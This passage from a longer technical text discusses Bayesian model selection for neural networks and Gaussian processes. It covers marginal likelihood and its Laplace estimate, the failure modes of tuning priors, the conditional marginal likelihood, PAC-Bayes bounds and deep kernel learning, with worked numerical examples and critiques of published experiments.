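With ten hyperparameters and ten candidate values for each, a full grid for cross-validation has ten billion combinations. The marginal likelihood usually has a gradient with respect to each hyperparameter, and computing it takes only the training data. In the two-point example, the log marginal likelihood as a function of the prior variance $t$ is

$$-\log 2\pi - \tfrac12\log(1 + 2t) - \frac{4}{1+2t}, \qquad \text{with slope} \quad \frac{8}{(1+2t)^2} - \frac{1}{1+2t} .$$

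At $t = 1$ the slope is $5/9$, so gradient ascent raises $t$ until the slope reaches zero at $t = 3.5$.

People who work with Gaussian processes routinely maximize the marginal likelihood to tune kernel hyperparameters such as the length-scale, the distance over which function values stay correlated. According to Lotfi and colleagues, this method works much better than cross-validation.

The marginal likelihood can also be used to select constraints, such as requiring a model to give the same output when an image is rotated. Maximum likelihood never favours a constraint, because the unconstrained model can always fit at least as well. Suppose that the two observations of 2 belong to an image and its rotated copy. A rotation-invariant model gives both the same $w$, with prior variance 1, and has a negative log marginal likelihood of 3.72. A model with a separate $w$ for each image has the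 same maximum likelihood, but its negative log marginal likelihood is $2 \times 2.27 = 4.53$. The marginal likelihood therefore favours the invariant model by a factor of 2.2. If the observations had been 2 and −2, the invariant model would have had a value of 6.39 against the same 4.53, and the marginal likelihood would have favoured the model with separate weights.

Lotfi and colleagues give another example, principal component analysis, which describes data by a few directions of variation. Maximum likelihood always selects the largest number of directions available, while the marginal likelihood finds the true number when there is enough data.

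In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) argue that the marginal likelihood is promising but rarely used in deep learning because it is hard to estimate. They developed an estimate, based on the Laplace approximation, that can be used to choose architectures and hyperparameters and to tune some of the hyperparameters during training. They report that their method outperformed cross-validation.

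### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on one of its peaks, $\hat w$. For a model with $k$ parameters, this gives

$$\log p(D \mid M) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat w) + \log p(\hat w) + \frac k2 \log 2\pi + \frac12 \log\det \Sigma .$$

Here $\Sigma$, the covariance of the fitted normal distribution, is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)]$ at the peak. The formula is exact if the posterior is normal. For the two-point example with $t = 1$, the four terms are −2.2823, −1.8078, 0.9189 and −0.5493, which add up to the correct value, −3.7205.

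A network with a million weights has a million million second derivatives, so practical versions approximate the matrix that holds them. Immer and colleagues use the Gauss–Newton approximation, which needs only first derivatives of the network's outputs. To save more memory, one can keep only the diagonal of the matrix or use a compact "Kronecker-factored" form for each layer.

To see how the estimate penalises large networks, suppose that every weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. The number $\lambda$ is the *prior precision*, and it acts as weight decay during training. Let $h_j$ be the curvature of the training loss (the total negative log-likelihood) in the $j$-th principal direction around the peak, which measures how firmly the data determine the weights in that direction. The formula then becomes

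$$\log p(D \mid M) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat w) - \frac\lambda2 \|\hat w\|^2 - \frac12 \sum_{j=1}^k \log\Big(1 + \frac{h_j}{\lambda}\Big).$$

A direction about which the data say nothing has $h_j = 0$ and adds no penalty. How much the other directions add depends heavily on $\lambda$:

| Curvature $h_j$ | Penalty at $\lambda = 100$ | Penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Penalty at $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
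| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.20 | 3.45 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 4.61 | 6.91 |

When the precision $\lambda$ is high, only firmly determined directions add much to the penalty, but when it is low, almost every direction does, and the estimate is close to a parameter count. If a network has 100,000 directions with a curvature of 1, their total penalty is about 500 at $\lambda = 100$ and about 345,000 at $\lambda = 0.001$. The second penalty is larger than the total loss from guessing uniformly among 100 classes for 50,000 images, which is about 230,000.

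Keeping only the diagonal makes the penalty even larger. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their sum, each has a curvature of 1,000, and $\lambda = 1$. The full matrix gives a penalty of 3.80 because the data determine only the sum. The diagonal version gives 6.91 because it assumes the data determine each weight separately.

The *Bayesian information criterion* is cruder. It ignores the prior and subtracts $\frac k2 \log n$ from the maximum log-likelihood. For LeNet, the smallest of the six image classifiers discussed earlier, with 62,006 parameters, this penalty is about 335,000 on 50,000 images. Guessing uniformly among ten classes has a log-likelihood of about −115,000, so the criterion would rank guessing above LeNet even if LeNet fit the data perfectly.

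### Missing peaks

Another error in the Laplace approximation comes from using only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues show this with a model in which an observation is normal with mean $\sin(w)$ and variance 1, and $w$ has a uniform prior between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Because the sine repeats, widening the prior from $\alpha = \pi$ to $\alpha = 10\pi$ gives ten times as many peaks, each with a tenth of the prior density, so the marginal likelihood stays exactly the same. The Laplace approximation includes only one of these peaks, so its estimate falls by a factor of ten.

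Neural networks have many such peaks. For example, reordering the units of a hidden layer leaves the network's function unchanged, so with 50 units each solution has $50!$ equivalent copies. If the copies don't overlap, counting only one of them lowers the estimated log marginal likelihood by about 148. The shortfall grows with the width of the layer, which biases comparisons against wider networks.

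Other peaks correspond to different functions, and a Bayesian model average can predict better by combining them. Lotfi and colleagues argue that tuning the prior's width with the Laplace approximation may therefore select a prior too narrow to include solutions worth averaging.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. A variational bound, which subtracts the KL divergence from the average fit, covers a wider region than the curvature at a single point does. However, it usually also describes only one peak, and fitting it takes many optimisation steps. Sampling from the prior and averaging the likelihoods gives an unbiased estimate, but for a large network practically no random draw fits the data. Better sampling methods exist, but Lotfi and colleagues report that nobody had yet applied them successfully to models with millions of parameters.

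The approximation also assumes that training has reached a peak of the posterior. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) finds that the approximation's assumptions fit poorly with stochastic training and normalisation layers, and recommends changes to the method. A normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the preceding weights by a positive constant doesn't change the network's predictions. Shrinking those weights raises their prior density without worsening the fit, so the posterior has no peak where those weights are nonzero.

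### Ranking 25 networks

Immer and colleagues wrote that to choose between trained models, "we only need to choose the model with a higher LML value", where LML is the log marginal likelihood. In a 2022 ICML paper, Lotfi and colleagues tested this on 25 convolutional and residual networks of different depths and widths. They recreated Immer and colleagues' set-up, trained each network for 250 epochs on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets, and estimated the marginal likelihood with Kronecker-factored Laplace approximations. They then compared the networks' ranking by estimated marginal likelihood with their ranking by test accuracy of the Bayesian model average.

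The correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy depended on the prior precision $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 100$, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As $\lambda$ decreased, the correlation weakened and then became increasingly negative, although the test accuracies hardly changed. We would expect this reversal from the penalty formula, because at low precision the estimate ranks networks mostly by size, with smaller ones higher, and larger networks in this collection tended to be more accurate.

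Tuning the precision by marginal likelihood improved the ranking because it selected high precisions. With one precision for the whole network, the correlation was positive overall only because the comparison mixed two families of networks, and it was still negative among the convolutional networks alone. Using a separate precision for each layer raised the correlation. MacKay had observed the same improvement from layer-wise priors thirty years earlier.

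The fixed-precision results are therefore not a fair test of Immer and colleagues' procedure, which tunes the precision. But Lotfi and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't prescribe tuning exactly one precision per layer. Tuning only a single global precision was not enough for the convolutional networks, while tuning a prior mean and variance for every weight would be too much. Users can't check whether they chose correctly unless they already know which networks generalise well.

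The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the marginal likelihood from those of the Laplace approximation. Exact marginal likelihoods also fall when a prior is too vague, as in the two-point example, but the approximation can exaggerate this. Exact values might have ranked the networks better, but nobody can compute them for networks of this size, so the estimate is what matters to a practitioner.

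### Overfitting by tuning the prior

If the user tunes enough of the prior, the Occam penalty disappears. In the two-point example, if the user can adjust both the mean and the variance of the prior, the marginal likelihood is highest for a mean of 2 and a variance of 0. Its negative logarithm is then 1.84, the same as the loss of the best fit. This prior turns the model into a "Sure Thing" hypothesis about $w$, because it puts all its probability on $w = 2$ and no later observation can change the estimate.

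Lotfi and colleagues use Gaussian processes to demonstrate the problem. They drew 100 evenly spaced points from a smooth random function and trained two models on the first 50. One model had a constant mean. The other used a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units as its mean, whose weights they tuned by marginal likelihood. The first model did not extrapolate especially well, but its uncertainty was reasonable. The second fitted the training points closely, but its predictions for the remaining 50 were wrong and very confident.

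The earlier formula for the marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process shows what went wrong. With a nonzero mean $\mu$, its first term becomes $\tfrac12 (y - \mu)^\top C^{-1} (y - \mu)$, where $C$ is again the covariance of the observed values. The determinant penalises flexibility, but it doesn't depend on the mean. With one input, the network has 2,701 adjustable weights for 50 data points, and the formula has no penalty for them. Once the mean fits the points, a smaller $C$ lowers the total further, and the model becomes overconfident.

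Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2017 paper that proposed a similar model and suggested that Bayesian inference could help reduce its overfitting. They also object to MacKay's advice to look for new model structures with higher evidence when evidence and generalisation disagree. A wider search can find better models, but it can also find priors fitted to the training data, and a PAC-Bayes bound for a prior fixed in advance doesn't cover those priors.

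Tuning hyperparameters by marginal likelihood can also cause underfitting. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 datasets from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 4, then tuned the length-scale by marginal likelihood. The selected values were too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 points, which made the fitted curves too smooth. The bias disappeared with more data. In another experiment, they varied a hyperparameter that controls how strongly distant function values are correlated. The marginal likelihood was an adequate guide to the best value when the model assumed the correct noise level, but when the model assumed twice the true noise level, the marginal likelihood was highest about where the test log-likelihood was lowest.

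### Leaving out the early losses

Since the first sequential prediction losses depend mostly on the prior, one can simply leave them out. The *conditional log marginal likelihood* (CLML) is

$$\log p(D_{\ge m} \mid D_{<m}, M) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \log p(d_i \mid d_{<i}, M),$$

where $D_{<m}$ contains the first $m-1$ points and $D_{\ge m}$ the rest. It is the same as an ordinary log marginal likelihood for the remaining points, with the posterior from the first $m-1$ points as the prior.

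In the two-point example, leaving out the first loss reverses the choice. The total loss is 3.72 for the narrow prior and 4.51 for the diffuse one, but the losses on the second observation alone are 1.46 and 1.26. This reversal depends on a single data point. If the second observation had been 0 instead of 2, the losses on it would have been 1.46 and 2.25, and the choice would not have reversed. Starting the sum later reduces the influence of the prior but leaves fewer points to score the models on.

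The conditional version also depends on the order of the data, because the order determines which points count. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence. By Fong and Holmes's theorem, the average is the sum of the leave-$p$-out scores for $p$ from 1 to $n - m + 1$. If only the last point counts, this is leave-one-out cross-validation. Lotfi and colleagues point out that others, including James Berger and Luis Pericchi in 1996, had used similar quantities to compare hypotheses whose priors can't be normalised. Their own contribution is to use the conditional version for neural networks and for tuning hyperparameters.

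In the example of curves made of waves, the conditional marginal likelihood selected the order-9 model, which predicted better than the order-3 model. The paper gives a value of 28.9 for order 9, using the last 15 or so of the 100 points. This can't be right, because with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, no predictor can score more than 1.38 per point, or about 22 in total. It may be a copying error, since 28.9 is also the order-9 model's full log marginal likelihood. The learning curves still support choosing the order-9 model.

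### A bound with a data-dependent prior

A PAC-Bayes prior can't depend on the data that the bound uses, but it can depend on other data. Lotfi and colleagues therefore put the posterior from the first $m-1$ points in place of the prior in Germain and colleagues' bound for losses between $a$ and $b$. With $N = n - m + 1$ remaining points,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}[R(w)] \le a + \frac{b-a}{1 - e^{a-b}}\Big[1 - e^a \sqrt[N]{p(D_{\ge m} \mid D_{<m}, M)\,\delta}\,\Big].$$

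In the earlier example, the loss lay between 1 and 4, $\delta$ was 0.05, and an average sequential loss of 1.5 over 1,000 points gave a bound of 2.25. If the model has improved so that the average over the last 200 points is 1.4, the new bound is 2.07. If that average were still 1.5, the bound would rise slightly to 2.27, because it uses fewer points.

Lotfi and colleagues see this as another reason to use the conditional version, and they cite evidence that data-dependent priors often give tighter bounds than the best fixed prior. But the bound has the same permanent gap as the original. It also covers only one model, so tuning by the conditional marginal likelihood invalidates it, just as tuning by the full one does. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the conditional marginal likelihood can overfit, and in the length-scale experiment it had almost the same bias as the full one.

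### Scoring the image classifiers

For the image classifiers, Lotfi and colleagues estimated the conditional marginal likelihood as follows:

1. They trained each network on 80% of the training data and fitted a Laplace approximation to the same 80%.
2. They multiplied the approximation's covariance by a factor $T$, chosen to give the model average its highest accuracy on another 5% of the data.
3. They computed the log predictive likelihood of the remaining 15%, using 20 draws from the rescaled approximation.

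The best $T$ was generally between 0.001 and 0.1. Even $T = 0.1$ reduces the standard deviations to about a third of what the Laplace approximation gives, so the procedure evaluates a much more concentrated posterior than the one in the marginal likelihood estimate.

Networks that ranked higher by this score tended to have higher test accuracy after training on the full dataset. On CIFAR-100, this held at every prior precision from 100 down to 0.000001, and it also held for test log-likelihood. The score depends only on predictions, so it has no penalty for the number of weights.

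The largest convolutional networks were exceptions. They were accurate, but their overconfidence gave them poor scores. When Lotfi and colleagues corrected the networks' confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by a constant before they become probabilities, the scores agreed better with accuracy.

They also repeated the test using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics instead of the Laplace approximation. This method adds noise to gradient descent so that it approximately samples from the posterior. The results were similar, again except for the largest networks, so the good ranking is not just an effect of the Laplace approximation or of the factor $T$.

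### Joint predictions and validation loss

The procedure sets aside 20% of the training data, so it loses one of the main advantages of the marginal likelihood. This raises the question of how it differs from a validation loss. In a 2024 ICLR blog post, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, Kirsch questions how applicable and effective the conditional marginal likelihood is in deep learning.

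Part of the criticism concerns the difference between joint and individual predictions. Kirsch notes that the conditional marginal likelihood is the joint probability of all held-out points, so it includes what the model learns from some of these points about the others. Validation and test losses score each point separately, with no learning from the other held-out points, so they are more relevant to someone who will use the fitted model without updating it.

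An example from Lotfi and colleagues shows how the total validation loss and the joint loss can differ. Suppose there are two held-out points and two posterior draws. One draw gives the observed outcomes probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Averaged over the draws, each outcome has a probability of 0.5, so the total validation loss is $-\log 0.25 = 1.39$. But each draw gives the pair a joint probability of 0.09, so the joint loss is $-\log 0.09 = 2.41$. The joint loss is higher because, after the first point, Bayes' rule puts 90% of the weight on the draw that predicted it well, and this draw predicts the second point badly. If one draw had given both outcomes a probability of 0.9 and the other had given both 0.1, the validation loss would still be 1.39, but the joint loss would be 0.89.

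With many held-out points and few draws, the joint estimate has a more serious problem. It averages 20 products, each with one factor per image. The average can't be higher than the largest product or lower than a twentieth of it, so the estimated loss is within $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ of the total loss of the best single draw. If the 15% contains 7,500 images, this is a difference of at most 0.0004 per image. A joint estimate from 20 draws is then practically the validation loss of the luckiest draw, and it shows almost none of the benefit of averaging. Lotfi and colleagues criticise the ordinary marginal likelihood for reflecting single posterior draws more than the Bayesian model average, and this objection applies to a joint estimate of their own measure too. (Their description of the third step could also mean a sum of separate losses, which would make it an ordinary validation loss of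 the model average.)

Kirsch also separates two versions of the measure, both of which Lotfi and colleagues describe. One uses a single split and depends on the order of the data, while the other averages over orders. The earlier objection about averaging over part of the learning curve applies to both, and Kirsch gives a simple binary regression task where this averaging leads to the wrong ranking.

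Lotfi and colleagues had answered some of these points in their paper before the blog post appeared. They say they never meant to find a measure very different from cross-validation, and that similarity to it is not a deficiency. They also describe the difference between joint and individual predictions, and expect it to be small for well-calibrated networks because different draws then disagree less.

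They also compared the measures on CIFAR-100 at a prior precision of 0.1. The conditional marginal likelihood ranked networks by test accuracy better than the validation loss at the posterior peak did. Across all networks, that loss correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction, because single solutions tend to be overconfident. But the validation loss of the Bayesian model average did about as well as the conditional marginal likelihood. For ranking architectures, the improvement seems to come from averaging the predictions and scoring them on held-out data, and a practitioner could get it from the model average's validation loss, which is simpler.

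### Deep kernel learning

The marginal likelihood is more promising for tuning many hyperparameters by gradient. In *deep kernel learning*, a neural network transforms the inputs, and a Gaussian process makes predictions from the result. All the network's weights count as hyperparameters of the kernel. The exact marginal likelihood has a closed form, so it doesn't need a Laplace approximation.

Lotfi and colleagues trained such models on standard regression datasets, with 100 to 700 training points. Their networks had two hidden layers of 50 units and two outputs, or 3,202 weights for a dataset with ten inputs. They maximised either the full marginal likelihood or the conditional marginal likelihood of the last 10% of the points given the first 90%. Maximising the conditional version gave lower test errors when there were few training points, and the gap closed as the number of points grew.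 Conditioning on a larger share of the data generally helped, although the results were not very sensitive to the exact share.

This pattern fits their explanation. A network that transforms the inputs well may also support many functions that don't match the data, and the full marginal likelihood penalises the network for these functions when there is little data. The conditional version evaluates the kernel only after the first 90% of the points have ruled out most of them.

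Two other experiments tested transfer to new tasks. In one, models trained to estimate the angle of a head from photographs had to do this for people not in the training data. In the other, models trained on characters from the Omniglot dataset had to classify characters from EMNIST. The table gives averages over ten runs with standard errors.

| Task | Kernel | Full marginal likelihood | Conditional |
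|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, squared error | RBF | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.066 ± 0.08 |
| Head pose, squared error | Spectral | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.076 ± 0.05 |
| Characters, accuracy (%) | Cosine | 73.06 ± 2.36 | 75.34 ± 0.35 |
| Characters, accuracy (%) | Cosine, batch-normalised | 75.06 ± 1.10 | 76.03 ± 0.57 |
| Characters, accuracy (%) | Linear | 75.97 ± 0.70 | 75.64 ± 0.38 |

Lotfi and colleagues write that the conditional version consistently did better with the same kernel, but it did slightly worse with the linear kernel. If the runs were independent, none of the five differences is larger than its standard error. The transfer results are therefore weak evidence for the method, and the regression results with little data support it better.

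### Where practice stands

Maximising the marginal likelihood is still the usual way to choose a Gaussian process's kernel hyperparameters when there are only a few. The risk of overfitting is then small, but it grows when a neural network becomes part of the mean or the kernel. Developers of variational autoencoders, which learn to generate data such as images, treat the whole generating network as a hyperparameter and train it by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

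Immer and colleagues reported in 2021 that most methods for other deep networks relied on validation data. Their approach is most attractive when such data are scarce or there are too many hyperparameters for a validation search. A cautious user would tune the prior precision of each layer, compare only a few networks, and check the selected one on held-out data. Lotfi and colleagues also accept cautious use of the marginal likelihood as a guide when there are few candidates.

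A low PAC-Bayes bound is useful as a certificate for a particular network, but a designer who minimised the bound would often choose a worse network. According to Lotfi and colleagues, researchers get the tightest bounds for large networks by compressing them, which involves pruning weights, storing the rest with fewer digits, and restricting training to a small subspace. This lowers the KL divergence, and therefore the bound, but makes the networks predict worse. Adding parameters usually raises the bound and improves predictions. These bounds also use posteriors chosen to make the bound low, often a single normal distribution, that can be very far from the Bayesian posterior. When they are, the bound has no direct relation to the marginal likelihood.

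When data are plentiful, there may be little need for either tool. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes if you only train for one epoch* (2024) argues that Bayesian inference can be understood as minimising the expected loss on new data. Maximum-likelihood training also minimises this loss if it uses each example only once, and the losses recorded during training then already estimate the current generalisation risk.

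At a March 2026 workshop on Bayesian model choice, Fortuin, who worked with Immer on the 2021 estimate, presented the marginal likelihood, compression and PAC-Bayes as three perspectives on what makes a model simple.
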